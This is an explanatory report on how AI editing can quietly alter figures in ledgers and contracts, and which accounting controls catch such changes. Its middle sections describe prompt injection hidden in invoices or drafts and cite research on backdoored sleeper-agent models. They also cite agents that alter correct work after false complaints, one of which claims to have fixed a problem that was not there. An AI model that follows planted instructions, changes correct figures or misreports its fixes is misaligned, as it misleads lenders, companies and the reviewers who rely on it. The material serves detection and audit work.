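# Detecting small tampering with figures in documents edited by AI

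## What counts as tampering, and the example used throughout

Banks lend against companies' reported earnings, and courts enforce the numbers in signed contracts. Accountants and lawyers therefore rely on controls, which are routine steps meant to prevent wrong figures or find them afterwards. Most of these controls date from a time when a person typed every figure. AI systems now edit ledgers, financial statements and contracts too, and an AI that rewrites a document can change a number along with the wording. The subject here is whether the controls in ordinary use would catch one such wrong figure in a document that otherwise looks right.

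### From source to signature

A figure in a set of accounts starts out in another document. Suppose a supplier delivers steel to a manufacturing company and sends an invoice for $48,200. A clerk or a piece of software enters the amount in the purchases ledger, the running list of what the company has bought and from whom. At the end of the month, someone adds up the ledger and enters the total in the general ledger, which gathers the totals from all the company's ledgers. An accountant uses the general ledger to prepare the financial statements, and the directors sign them. By then the $48,200 is part of a larger total, and a director who wanted to see it separately would have to trace it back through the ledgers to the invoice. The bank also has a record of the amount, because the company paid by transfer.

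A contract term goes through fewer steps. The two sides agree on a number, often in an email or a short summary of terms, and a lawyer writes it into a draft. The draft goes back and forth until both sides sign, and nobody adds the number to any other figure during that time.

An AI can now edit at nearly every stage in between. It can fill in ledger entries from invoices, tidy a spreadsheet, redraft a clause or merge one side's comments into a contract. It often outputs a whole new document even when someone asked for only one edit. Sometimes a figure in the new document differs from the original, and the difference could be anywhere in the file.

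Recent figures give only a rough picture of AI adoption. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 86% of 196 responding firms use AI, compared with 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022, though the regulators caution that the respondents and the scope of the survey changed between rounds. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), a news report on the survey, covers its findings on AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answering questions. Of the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire, 80% had deployed agents and 46% had agents that execute actions within predefined rules, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. Even counting plans for the coming year, no more than 9% expected to use agents for sensitive acts such as initiating payments. So in most of these firms,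 a person still seems to make the payment or sign the document after the AI has done its work, and much depends on what that person would notice.

Other surveys give lower numbers. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites one from early 2025 in which 21% of financial and real estate firms had adopted AI. Some of the gap is due to the surveys' different dates, and some is probably due to firm size, since across the economy larger firms had adopted AI at more than twice the rate of smaller ones.

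The State Bar of Texas' *Texas attorneys AI use more than doubled since 2024* (2026) puts AI use among Texas attorneys at 62%, up from 30% two years earlier, with legal research the most common purpose. Drafting is closer to the concern here, and the nearest figure for it comes from LexisNexis, which sells AI tools to lawyers, so its numbers may run high. LexisNexis' *Scaling up* reports that 94% of 543 UK legal professionals use generative AI, and Local Government Lawyer's *Survey finds widespread adoption of AI by legal professionals* gives 53% for drafting. None of these percentages measures how many ledgers or contracts an AI has edited.

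The person who signs the result remains responsible for it. *Misuse of AI* (2026), a warning notice from the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) in England and Wales, holds solicitors accountable for their work however they prepared it.

### Integrity, confidentiality and accuracy

A wrong figure damages a document's integrity. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2011) for federal information security describes integrity as "guarding against improper information modification or destruction" and confidentiality as "preserving authorized restrictions on access and disclosure". If a competitor steals a copy of the purchases ledger, confidentiality is lost because the competitor learns every price the company pays, but the figures are unchanged. If someone changes $48,200 to $42,800, the ledger is wrong even though nobody outside has learned anything. A password helps to keep strangers out of the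 ledger, but it doesn't stop an editor who has the password from changing a figure.

An AI editor has permission to change the file, which makes some standard definitions awkward to apply. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), under *data integrity*, describes data that "has not been altered in an unauthorized manner". Here, the user asked the AI to edit the ledger, so the AI was authorized to edit the file but not to make this one change. An access log would show nothing wrong. The statute's word "improper" fits this case better.

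Definitions also differ on whether accidental changes count. Another entry, NIST's *DI*, covers change in an "unauthorized or accidental manner", so a typing slip destroys integrity just as sabotage does. This is the sensible reading for someone who has to rely on the accounts, since a wrong figure misleads whatever its cause. Small changes also count, since one of NIST's definitions of integrity is "the ability to detect even minute changes in the data".

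Integrity is separate from accuracy. According to a note from an industrial security standard, reproduced in the *Data Integrity* entry of the IADC Lexicon, a drilling-industry glossary, integrity concerns "constancy of and confidence in data values", not what the values represent or whether their source is trustworthy. Suppose the supplier overcharged, and the steel should have cost $42,800 at the agreed prices. A ledger entry of $48,200 is then inaccurate but has integrity, because it matches the invoice. If an AI changed the entry to $42,800 unasked, the ledger would become accurate by luck but lose its integrity.

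The *data integrity* entry in ATIS's telecommunications glossary gives several definitions. The most useful for an accountant is that computerized data has integrity when it "is the same as that in the source documents", because an accountant can check this by comparing the two.

### What makes a change an attack

An integrity attack is a deliberate change to a record that makes it false while it still looks genuine. The paper *Data Integrity*, a plan for helping organisations recover from attacks on their data, works through scenarios of ransomware, data destruction and manipulation by an insider. Victims of ransomware or destruction soon find out because their files won't open or are gone, but a manipulated file still works. An AI with permission to edit is in the same position as the insider, and a small change to a number is about the hardest kind of manipulation to notice.

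Tampering can also look exactly like an honest error. Changing $48,200 to $42,800 swaps two neighbouring digits, which is a common bookkeeping slip. (Swapping two digits always changes a number by a multiple of nine, here $5,400, and bookkeepers use this to trace such slips.) The altered entry alone can't reveal whether the change was deliberate, but the rest of the document may. A slip can occur anywhere and tends to leave inconsistencies, such as a total that no longer adds up, whereas someone who means to deceive can choose the figure that matters and adjust the totals to match.

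Invented content is a different failure, and at present a better known one. The SRA warns of "hallucinations", meaning fictitious cases, references or factual assertions that an AI generates and that may look convincing. A lawyer can discover a made-up court case by searching for it and finding nothing. With an altered figure, the supplier and invoice number are real, so a reviewer who checks only that the invoice exists, without reading the amount, will miss the change.

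If a manager has an AI produce a fake invoice, the manager is committing the fraud and the AI is a tool. In the cases considered here, the user is honest and asked for an ordinary edit, so any deliberate tampering must come from elsewhere. It might come through prompt injection, which is text hidden in a document or web page that an AI reads as an instruction, or from someone who interfered with the model during its training. Whether a model could itself intend to deceive is a harder question, but the controls don't depend on the answer, because comparing the ledger with the invoice gives the same result regardless of who or what changed the ledger.

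### The company and its three altered figures

The company that bought the steel is fictional. Its purchases ledger has 10,000 entries that total $10 million, and its loan agreement limits its debt to 3.0 times its yearly earnings. The company has an AI edit both documents, say to tidy the supplier names in the ledger and modernise the wording of the agreement. While doing this, the AI might also make any of the following three changes.

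In Change A, the AI turns the invoice of $48,200 into $42,800 and touches nothing else. The entries now add up to $9,994,600, while the total at the foot of the ledger is still $10,000,000. (In a spreadsheet that recalculates its own total, the total would move too, and the mismatch would turn up one step later, against the figure that someone had already carried to the general ledger.)

In Change B, the AI alters a figure and every figure in the document that depends on it. For the same invoice, the entry, the supplier's balance, the month's subtotal and the ledger total all fall by $5,400. The ledger still adds up, but its total is wrong. Only records outside the ledger, such as the supplier's copy of the invoice and the bank's record of the payment, still show the right amount.

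In Change C, the AI raises the limit in the loan agreement from 3.0 to 3.5. No total or other figure depends on the limit, and the clause reads as naturally with 3.5 as it did with 3.0.

These changes are small. The $5,400 is about 0.05% of the company's purchases. Small changes matter because so much in finance and law depends on thresholds, such as loan limits. *FormaFin* (Hall and Eiers, 2026), a study of software for monitoring such limits, quotes a clause much like the company's, "Total Debt to EBITDA of not more than 3.0 to 1.0", where EBITDA is earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. If the company has EBITDA of $4 million a year and owes $13 million, it breaches a limit of 3.0, which allows $12 million of debt, but not a limit of 3.5, which allows $14 million. Hall and Eiers note from earlier research that breaches are frequent and shift control rights to the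 lender. The lender may then be able to demand early repayment or insist on new terms. Change C takes that power away from the lender in a case where the lender bargained for it.

Even the $5,400 change can hide a breach if the company is close enough to the limit, which is three times earnings. With debts of $12,010,000 and earnings of $4,000,000, the company is $10,000 over the true limit. Change B lowers recorded purchases by $5,400, which raises earnings by the same amount if the steel counts as a cost of that year. The limit then rises by $16,200 to $12,016,200, and the accounts no longer show a breach.

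### Controls, and how to measure them

A preventive control acts before a wrong figure takes effect, as when a second person must approve the ledger before anyone pays from it. A detective control looks for the wrong figure afterwards, as when someone compares the ledger with the bank statement each month. The same check can be either kind, depending on when it is done. A lawyer who compares the last two drafts of the loan agreement before the signing can prevent Change C. A week after the signing, that comparison can only detect the change, because the company and its lender have already signed a contract with 3.5 in it.

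Many controls compare one record with another, and they are only as reliable as the second record. An independent source is a record that the person or AI who made the edit could not also have changed, such as a statement obtained directly from the bank. A copy of that statement in a folder where the AI can edit files does not qualify, even if it looks official. The ledger's own total does not qualify either, which is why the figures still add up after Change B.

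Two rates describe how well a check performs. Recall is the share of real errors that it finds. The false alarm rate is the share of correct documents that it wrongly flags, or of correct entries if it checks each entry separately. Neither rate is enough by itself, because a reviewer can reach 100% recall by flagging everything or avoid all false alarms by flagging nothing.

When errors are rarer, more of a check's flags are false, even if its recall and false alarm rate stay the same. Hall and Eiers used formulas to check the answers that language models gave to 2,527 questions about loan limits. One of the models, Mistral-7B, got only 24.1% of its answers right. The check caught 99.7% of its errors and wrongly flagged 5.3% of its correct answers, which works out at roughly 1,900 true alarms and 30 false ones. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got 97.0% right. The check's rates were nearly as good for this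 model, catching 95.6% of its errors and wrongly flagging 5.7% of its correct answers, but that gives about 70 true alarms and 140 false ones, so a reviewer would find nothing wrong in two out of three flagged answers.

One altered entry among 10,000 is a much harder case. A check with perfect recall and a 1% false alarm rate would flag the steel invoice along with about 100 unaltered entries, and someone would then have to read them all closely enough to notice two swapped digits.

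## How figures change when an AI edits a document

An AI that writes $42,800 where the invoice has $48,200 may have swapped two digits by accident. It may also have followed an instruction that an outsider planted in a document, or changed the figure to serve an aim of its own. Researchers have measured accidents over thousands of runs. They know about planted instructions mostly from demonstrations, and about models' own aims only from laboratory results.

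### Why a figure can change when nobody asked

When a person corrects a supplier's name in a spreadsheet, the other cells stay as they were. An AI that returns a whole new file has to generate every cell again. A language model produces text in tokens, which are short pieces of words or numbers, and picks each one according to how probable it is given all the text before it, including the original file. It nearly always reproduces an entry of $48,200 correctly. But when it makes a mistake, the result is likely to be another believable amount, such as $42,800, because that fits the surrounding words just as well.

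A model is more likely to make a copying error somewhere in a long file than in a short one. Suppose it miscopies one entry in 100,000, and each error is independent of the others. If it rewrites the company's ledger of 10,000 entries, there is about a 10% chance of at least one wrong entry, even if the user only wanted one name corrected. An accident can also look like Change B. If the model miscopies the steel invoice and then recalculates the total instead of copying the old one, the total will match the entries despite the error.

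With a targeted edit, the model outputs only the change and an ordinary program applies it, so the rest of the file stays identical. *Don't Let the Model Write the YAML* (Davineni, 2026) compared targeted edits with rewriting the whole file on 83 tasks, each changing a single value in a configuration file, which holds a computer system's settings. Each model tried each task five times. When rewriting the whole file, the small model Gemini 3.7 Flash was correct in only 2.4% of its 415 runs and altered an unrelated line in all the others. The more capable Claude Sonnet 5 was correct in 97.6%, or all but 10 runs. Those 10 failures were spread over six tasks, all of which Sonnet 5 got right in other runs. One correct result therefore doesn't guarantee that the same request will succeed again.

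In Davineni's targeted method, the model names the setting and its new value, and a program replaces just those characters. All 415 runs were correct, as expected, since the program did the editing and the experimenter had supplied the right change. About 80 of the 83 tasks concerned a single file, so the exact rates may not carry over to ledgers. But the reason for the difference should still apply, because a model that never writes out the other entries can't miscopy them.

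Targeted edits can still land in the wrong place. Davineni also had Sonnet 5 write its edits as diffs, a standard format that lists the lines to remove and add. A tolerant patching program applied 96% of them, but 14% of those produced a wrong file and no error message. In tests for *Copy-as-Decode* (2026), 11 of 97 search-and-replace edits failed, all because the text to be replaced occurred more than once and the program changed the first match. If two clauses of the loan agreement contain "3.0 to 1.0", an edit meant for one could change the other.

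Some models also make more changes than the task requires. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) examines this behavior in computer code. An accountant who asks a model to tidy supplier names may also get changes they didn't ask for.

### DELEGATE-52

One edit shows little about what happens to a document that an AI edits week after week. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested repeated editing in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, using a benchmark called DELEGATE-52 that has 310 work environments across 52 fields, from accounting to music notation. Each environment contains a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, usually five to ten editing tasks, and some related files that the tasks don't need.

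Laban and colleagues paired each edit with its inverse so that no one had to prepare a correct version of every edited document to check the results against. In their accounting example, the model splits the ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation, into separate files by type of expense. Then, in a new session with no memory of the first, it merges the files back into one ledger in date order. If the model does both steps perfectly, it restores the original ledger, so any difference is an error. A full run has ten such round trips, or 20 interactions, and includes different kinds of edit.

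For each field, a program compares the returned document with the original and gives it a score from 0 to 100. The program ignores formatting changes that don't alter the meaning. In a recipe, changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't affect the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers the score a lot.

All 19 models tested lost content. The average loss after 20 interactions was 50%, and even the three best models lost or altered about 25%. The table gives the scores of those three and two older models, and the share of runs with at least one large failure, meaning a drop of 10 points or more in a single round trip.

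| Model | Score after 2 interactions | Score after 20 interactions | Runs with a large failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 73.1 | 49.7% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 55.2% |
| GPT 5.1 | 90.8 | 60.5 | 68.8% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 14.7 | 96.4% |

In a single run, a model typically returns the document almost intact for several rounds and then loses 10 to 30 points or more at once. The decay looks slow and steady only when runs are averaged. These large drops account for at least 80% of the loss in every model. Gemini 3.1 Pro had none in 62% of its runs, and its smaller losses came to only about 3 points per run.

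Stronger models also do more of their damage by altering content than by deleting it. Laban and colleagues counted the items in each document, such as ledger entries, before and after a round trip. They attributed the loss from missing items to deletion and the rest to corruption, meaning content that is still there but wrong. If a ledger of 100 entries came back with 90 and scored 70, for example, deletion would explain 10 of the 30 lost points and corruption the other 20. Deletion explained 70% to 73% of the loss for GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, the two weakest models, but only 22% to 27% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Altered entries are harder for a reviewer to notice than missing ones, because the ledger stays the same length and the reviewer has to read it to find the errors.

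The results for financial documents are mixed. Laban and colleagues name earnings statements among the fields where models do worse. Accounting belongs to their group of structured records, in which GPT 5.2 scored 91.5 on average after one round trip, compared with 97.3 in science and engineering. Across all fields, though, GPT 5.2 did slightly better on documents with many numbers than on ordinary prose, so a contract may be at more risk than a ledger. (AccountingBench, a test in which AI keeps a company's monthly books, is closer to real bookkeeping and comes up under reconciliation.)

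Document length matters more. In a separate experiment on five kinds of document, including ledgers and spreadsheets, GPT 5.4's final score was 91.4 for documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 for documents of about 10,000. The company's ledger has 10,000 entries, so even at ten tokens an entry it would be ten times as long as the longest document tested.

Four GPT models scored about 6 points lower on average when they could read and write files and run code, even though a model that can run programs needn't retype the whole file. Philippe Laban told VentureBeat, a technology news site, that models can't reliably write a program for each kind of file, so they "resort to reading and rewriting entire files". He recommends narrow tools that make targeted edits, such as a function that moves one entry within a ledger.

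Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* later set out the study's limits. It describes the benchmark as a stress test and "not a measure of overall model capability, task success, or user outcomes". The benchmark has little human checking between steps, and its tools are simpler than those in commercial products, which may verify their own work. The note puts the loss for strong models at roughly 19% to 34% over 20 interactions, but under 1% for Python code. Microsoft sells AI for office work and has an interest in these qualifications, but they are fair, since few people would ask an AI to take a ledger apart and rebuild it ten times without looking at it. However, the note gives no scores for commercial products, so it doesn't show how much their extra checks help.

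The scores are also becoming out of date. The newest GPT model in the test dates from March 2026, and GPT models' scores had risen from 14.7 to 71.5 in the 16 months before that. Laban expects models to reach top scores soon if this continues. Models on sale in late 2026 probably lose less than 25%, though the earlier trend is not a measurement of the new models.

Even an up-to-date score would be an imperfect guide to Changes A, B and C. Anyone who checked a ledger's length or total would notice if a tenth of its entries were missing or garbled, but Change A affects only one entry in 10,000. If every entry counted equally, it would lower the score by a hundredth of a point, too little to notice in an average over hundreds of runs. A model could therefore score 99.9 and still alter a few entries in every ledger it edited.

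### The Xerox scanners

Machines can also make small, believable errors by accident, and the best-known case involved a scanner rather than a language model. In *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents*, the German computer scientist David Kriesel describes a construction plan that came out of a Xerox machine in July 2013 with the wrong room sizes. The scan labelled one room as about 22 square metres and the much larger room next to it as 14. In a table of costs, 65 had become 85. Someone spotted that error because costs in such tables normally rise from one line to the next.

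One copier's software saved space by cutting the image of a page into small pieces, grouping the pieces that looked alike, and storing only one piece from each group to use in place of the others. When it grouped a 6 with an 8, it could print a clean 8 where the 6 belonged. A poor copy is usually easy to spot because it is hard to read, but here the wrong figure was as legible as the right one. A language model that miscopies an amount works by quite different means, but it also produces a well-formed figure.

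Xerox took some time to establish what had gone wrong, and its support staff hadn't known that such a fault was possible. According to a correction to HuffPost UK's *Xerox Machines Randomly Changing Numbers On Documents Says Researcher David Kriesel*, the company said that the fault affected scans but not photocopies, and only if users had changed two settings. The claim about settings was wrong. On 9 August Kriesel reproduced the fault with the compression setting that Xerox had recommended, and on 12 August the company confirmed a software bug that could alter numbers in every compression mode. The bug was eight years old and affected hundreds of thousands of machines. Xerox released the first patches ten days later.

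So an ordinary office machine could alter figures for eight years before the fault became public. People noticed the errors in Kriesel's examples because the false figures didn't fit with those around them, and someone might find Change A the same way. A false figure that nothing nearby contradicts, like the limit in Change C, could have stayed in a scanned contract indefinitely.

Repeating the scan wouldn't always have revealed the errors. One of Kriesel's machines produced different errors in the construction plan on each run, so comparing two scans would have exposed them, but another made the same errors every time. Errors in AI edits can also vary between runs or recur. In Davineni's test, Claude Sonnet 5 failed on some runs and not others, while Gemini 3.7 Flash got 81 of the 83 tasks wrong on all five attempts.

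### Instructions planted by an outsider

A language model receives both the user's request and the document as text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell instructions from material it should only edit. Prompt injection exploits this by hiding instructions in the document. A supplier could hide them in an invoice it sends to a company, or the other side in a negotiation could hide them in a draft it returns with comments. Spreadsheet cells and notes can also contain hidden instructions. Unlike a random error, a planted instruction can target the one figure that matters to whoever wrote it.

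*Context Collapse, Part 3: AI Worming through Word* (2026), a post by Håkon Måløy on the Norwegian machine learning blog En Klype Salt, documents a case involving Microsoft Word. The subtitle likens the problem to a computer worm, which copies itself from one place to the next. Måløy gave Microsoft videos and the steps to reproduce the fault, then waited 144 days before publishing in July 2026. During that time, the company's security team worked with him on the analysis and a remedy, which is good evidence that the weakness was real. But the case was a researcher's demonstration and doesn't show that anyone has used the weakness to change a company's accounts.

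An outsider can lead an AI agent to change correct work by complaining openly, without giving an order. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests how AI agents respond when someone wrongly blames them for a problem. In each of 365 tasks, the agent starts with correct work, either its own or work it has taken over, and then receives a false complaint that doesn't name a fix. The files contain evidence supporting the existing work, but the agent can't reach the facts that would settle the matter. The right response is to leave the work alone and ask for more information.

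Many agents changed correct work, and the worst of the 14 models, MiniMax-M2.7, damaged it in 60% of runs. In one task, a teammate blames wrong totals on the agent's change to how a program handles money. Claude Sonnet 5 replied that the fix the finance team wanted was probably not the right one, while the much smaller Qwen-3.5-9B said it had fixed the problem. Stronger models often damaged correct work even after finding the evidence that supported it. Mao and colleagues also tried a safeguard that watches for warning signs as the agent works and blocks risky changes, which reduced the damage by 74%.

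Suppose the company's AI receives a message complaining that the ledger entry for the steel invoice is too high. The sender might be a fraudster or a colleague who has misread a column, and in either case the AI could lower a correct entry. The 60% is the worst result from a test that deliberately withheld the facts needed to decide. The task is much easier for an agent that can open the original invoice and does so.

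### An aim of the model's own

Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports laboratory work in which someone with access to a model could give it a hidden harmful behaviour, and other AI systems could detect the tampering. The company had not yet seen the technique in real use, according to Kobie (2026) in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*. The aim came from the person who tampered with the model, so this work is only indirect evidence about aims a model might develop by itself.

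There is no publicly known case in accounting or law of a model altering a figure to serve an aim of its own. The AI failures that have embarrassed lawyers in court, such as citations of cases that don't exist, look like accidents. But the lack of known cases is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because few people would recognise a case if they saw one. An accountant who finds two digits swapped in a ledger will probably assume it was a slip and correct it without asking why the AI wrote it.

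## Reconciliation: checking figures against each other and against outside records

Accountants usually find wrong figures by reconciliation, which means checking that two records of the same thing agree and explaining any difference. A clerk who adds up a ledger and compares the result with the total at its foot is testing internal agreement, which is whether figures within the company's own books match. Comparing the ledger with an independent source, such as a supplier's statement, tests external agreement.

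A company's accounts can be consistent with each other and still be false. According to the Journal of Accountancy, people at the Indian IT company Satyam created about 100 fictitious sales invoices a month from 2003 to 2008. The company recorded the sales both as revenue and as money that customers owed, so the accounts still added up. Asking the supposed customers would have exposed the invoices. *The Fabricator*, fraud guidance from Australia's Commonwealth Fraud Prevention Centre, lists reconciling two sets of records as a countermeasure.

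### Double entry and the trial balance

In double-entry bookkeeping, a clerk records each transaction in at least two accounts, as a debit in one and an equal credit in another. Debits increase assets and expenses, while credits increase debts, income and the owners' equity. When the steel arrives, the clerk debits $48,200 to purchases and credits the same amount to the account for money owed to suppliers. When the company pays, the clerk debits the supplier account, which cancels the debt, and credits the bank account.

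A trial balance lists the balance of every account in the general ledger, with debits in one column and credits in the other. Each transaction adds the same amount to both sides, so the two columns should have the same total. If someone changed only the debit for the steel to $42,800, the debit column would be $5,400 short. Most accounting software rejects an entry whose two sides differ, but a spreadsheet accepts it unless someone has added a check.

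Textbooks list several errors that leave the columns equal. With the steel invoice, they would look like this:

- Omission: the clerk never enters the invoice, so both columns lack $48,200.
- Wrong account: the clerk debits repairs instead of purchases. If the clerk debits machinery, which is an asset, profit also comes out too high.
- Wrong original amount: the clerk misreads the invoice and enters $42,800 on both sides.
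- Compensating errors: purchases are $5,400 too low, but someone has also recorded $5,400 too much rent.
- Full reversal: the clerk credits purchases and debits the supplier. The columns agree, though purchases are now wrong by $96,400, twice the amount of the invoice.

The trial balance doesn't reveal Change A or Change B. It uses totals from the general ledger, so the steel invoice doesn't appear in it separately. After Change A, the purchases ledger total is still correct. If the clerk carries that total to the general ledger, the trial balance and the accounts are right, and only the entry is wrong. The danger is that someone will notice the entries add up to less than the total and "correct" the total to match. That turns Change A into Change B, which has the same effect as misreading the invoice.

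### Control accounts and multiples of nine

Each control account in the general ledger gives the total of a more detailed ledger. At the end of the month, an accountant checks that the detailed ledger still adds up to that total. After Change A, the entries come to $5,400 less than the control account, so adding them up would reveal the discrepancy. But a list of supplier balances would still agree with the control account, because Change A doesn't alter the supplier's balance.

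Comparing the purchases ledger with the general ledger reveals Change B only if the clerk carried the total to the general ledger before the AI edited the purchases ledger. If the clerk did it afterwards, both ledgers have the same wrong figure. Checking the total against a note made before the edit would therefore reveal Change B with very little effort, provided the AI can't edit the note. This check wouldn't reveal two changes that cancel each other out.

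The size of a difference can help explain it. Swapping two neighbouring digits *a* and *b* turns 10*a* + *b* into 10*b* + *a*, a change of 9(*a* − *b*), multiplied by 10, 100 and so on if the digits are further to the left. Here 48,200 − 42,800 = 5,400, which is 9 × 6 × 100. So if the cause is a swap, the two digits differ by 6 and are in the thousands and hundreds columns.

This also narrows the search. The ledger's entries add up to too little, so the wrong entry's hundreds digit must be 6 more than its thousands digit, as in 42,800. Only four of the hundred possible digit pairs fit (0 and 6, 1 and 7, 2 and 8, 3 and 9). If the digits were evenly spread, the clerk would have to compare about 400 entries with their invoices instead of 10,000.

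The clue can mislead because one in every nine whole numbers is a multiple of nine. A misplaced decimal point also produces one, so entering $48,200 as $4,820 leaves a difference of $43,380, or 9 × 4,820. The clue is useless for Change B unless there is another record to compare the figure with, since otherwise there is no difference to divide.

### Bank and supplier records

In a bank reconciliation, an accountant compares the company's cash account with the bank's statement. The two rarely match, because each side records some items before the other does. Suppose the cash account shows $310,000 at the end of the month and the statement shows $322,400. The company has sent $15,000 of payments that the bank hasn't processed yet, and a customer's cheque for $2,500 hasn't cleared. Subtracting the payments and adding the cheque brings the bank's figure to $309,900. The bank has also charged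 a $100 fee that the company hasn't recorded, and subtracting it brings the cash account to $309,900 too.

A bank reconciliation confirms what the company paid, which may not be what it owed. Changes A and B affect the purchases ledger, but the cash account still shows the $48,200 that left the bank, so it agrees with the bank statement. Matching the payment to the ledger entry reveals the error, because the company seems to have overpaid the supplier by $5,400. If the AI had made the change before the company paid, matching wouldn't reveal it either, because the company would have sent $42,800 and its ledger, its cash account and the bank statement would all show that amount.

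The supplier's own statement lists the invoice at $48,200 in either case. An underpaid supplier will probably complain, but an overpaid one might keep quiet, so the company can't rely on complaints to find overpayments.

None of these records contains the limit in the loan agreement. The outside record for Change C is the lender's copy of the terms, and comparing versions of a contract is a separate control.

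### Ties between the financial statements

A company's three main financial statements share some figures. The balance sheet shows what the company owns and owes on one date, the income statement shows its revenue and costs for the year, and the cash flow statement shows how its cash changed. On the balance sheet, assets must equal liabilities plus equity. Net income, or profit, must be the same on the income statement and at the start of the cash flow statement, and the closing cash on the cash flow statement must match the cash on the balance sheet. Retained earnings, the profit the company has kept over the years, should grow by the year's profit minus dividends.

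An accountant who prepared the statements after Change B would find that all of these ties hold. Leaving tax aside, purchases are $5,400 too low, so profit and retained earnings are $5,400 too high. The net amount owed to suppliers is $5,400 too low, so the balance sheet still balances. The cash flow statement starts with $5,400 too much profit and then subtracts $5,400 for the fall in what the company owes, so the cash figure is correct and matches the bank's records.

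The table gives the results for each check, assuming that the company paid the supplier before the AI edited the ledger.

| Check | Change A | Change B | Change C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding up the purchases ledger | Finds it | Misses it | Doesn't apply |
| Trial balance | Misses it | Misses it | Doesn't apply |
| Control account | Finds it if someone adds up the entries | Finds it if the general ledger received its total before the edit | Doesn't apply |
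| Bank reconciliation | Misses it | Misses it | Doesn't apply |
| Matching payments to ledger entries | Finds it | Finds it | Doesn't apply |
| Supplier's statement, invoice by invoice | Finds it | Finds it | Doesn't apply |
| Ties between the statements | Misses it | Misses it | Doesn't apply |

### FinVerBench: errors in finished statements

An AI can also alter a figure in statements that are already complete, and checking the ties is then more likely to reveal the change. In *FINVERBENCH*, Panda (2026) changed one figure at a time in the annual filings of 43 large US companies, mostly by between 0.5% and 20%. This produced 1,942 altered sets of statements alongside the 43 originals. A simple program then tested 15 ties and flagged any set in which the two sides of a tie differed by more than 0.01%.

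The program found 52.8% of the errors. It raised no false alarms because Panda had discarded companies whose figures didn't agree and calculated some missing totals from the other figures. The 15 ties therefore held exactly in every original, which wouldn't be true of all real filings.

Recall depended on which figure Panda had changed. The program found every error that broke a link between two statements, such as a net income that differed between the income statement and the cash flow statement. It found only 31% of the errors in sums within a statement and 14% of those in comparisons with the previous year. Each tie is an equation with a tolerance so tight that a change of 0.5% breaks it, just as a change of 20% does. The program can't detect any change, large or small, to a figure that isn't in one of the 15 equations.

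The size of a change starts to matter when the checker tolerates larger discrepancies. Recall fell to 38.6% with a tolerance of 1% and to 3.7% with a tolerance of 20%. The $5,400 in Change A is 0.054% of the ledger's total, so a check with a tolerance of 0.01% would flag it and one with 0.1% would miss it. How large an error an auditor will accept is a question of materiality. In statements rounded to the nearest million dollars, $5,400 would usually disappear in the rounding.

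Panda also tried a version with 30 rules, which found every error but also flagged every unaltered statement. Many of the extra rules worked only if the published statement listed every item. One equated spending on equipment with all cash used for investment, though companies also buy other businesses and sell investments. The two sides of rules like this could differ by more than 1,000% in unaltered statements. A company's own accountants would do better with the same rules, because they can see the items that a published summary leaves out.

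Language models might allow for missing lines. Panda gave each of 14 models 105 sets of statements, 43 original and 62 altered, and asked it to check a list of ties step by step.

| Checker | Recall | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Program with 15 rules | 51.6% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50.0% | 20.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66.1% | 51.2% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 93.5% | 74.4% |
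| Llama 4 Scout | 87.1% | 83.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 98.4% | 95.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 95.3% |
| Seven others, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% |

Nine of the 14 models flagged at least 95% of the original statements. Their arithmetic was usually right. GPT-4.1, for example, added Cisco's cash, receivables and inventory and got $18.2 billion, then reported an error because the company's total current assets were $35.0 billion. The other $16.8 billion was in items that the simplified statement didn't list. The prompt probably encouraged this, since one of its questions was whether those three items equalled total current assets. Panda wrote a second prompt warning that some items might be missing, but the comparison of models used only the first. The false alarm rates may therefore be due as much to the prompt as to the models.

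Claude Sonnet 4's perfect score was also partly due to how Panda made the errors. Raising $532 million by 0.5% gives $534.66 million, and the decimals stand out in a statement that otherwise uses whole millions. In the study's most realistic test, Panda rounded the altered figures like the others, and the model found 49 of the 62 (79%), still with no false alarms.

Even so, with only 43 original statements, the result is consistent with an actual false alarm rate of up to about 8%. At that rate, if one set of statements in 100 contained an error, there would be about ten false alarms for each error found.

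Each altered document in this single-author study has only one error, but Panda points out that real fraud usually involves several coordinated changes. The 79% result therefore applies to changes like Change A in a finished statement, and it is generous because the smallest error tested was about $500,000. Change B would not break any ties between figures, so the models would have no mismatch to find.

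### When the preparer knows the test

The checks so far assume that whoever prepares the books records what happened and then sees whether the figures agree. AccountingBench, published by the research group Penrose Labs in July 2025, shows what can happen when the preparer has to make them agree before moving on. Penrose gave AI models a year of records from a real software company with millions of dollars in revenue. The models had to close the books each month, which means recording the month's transactions and reconciling the accounts. Penrose compared the models' balances with a certified public accountant's.

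Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* (2025) quotes Penrose's finding that the strongest models' balances after the first month were typically within 1% of the accountant's. Later in the year they were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars. Models put some transactions in the wrong category and recorded others before they had understood the source data. They then struggled to correct these mistakes, which led to more errors in later months.

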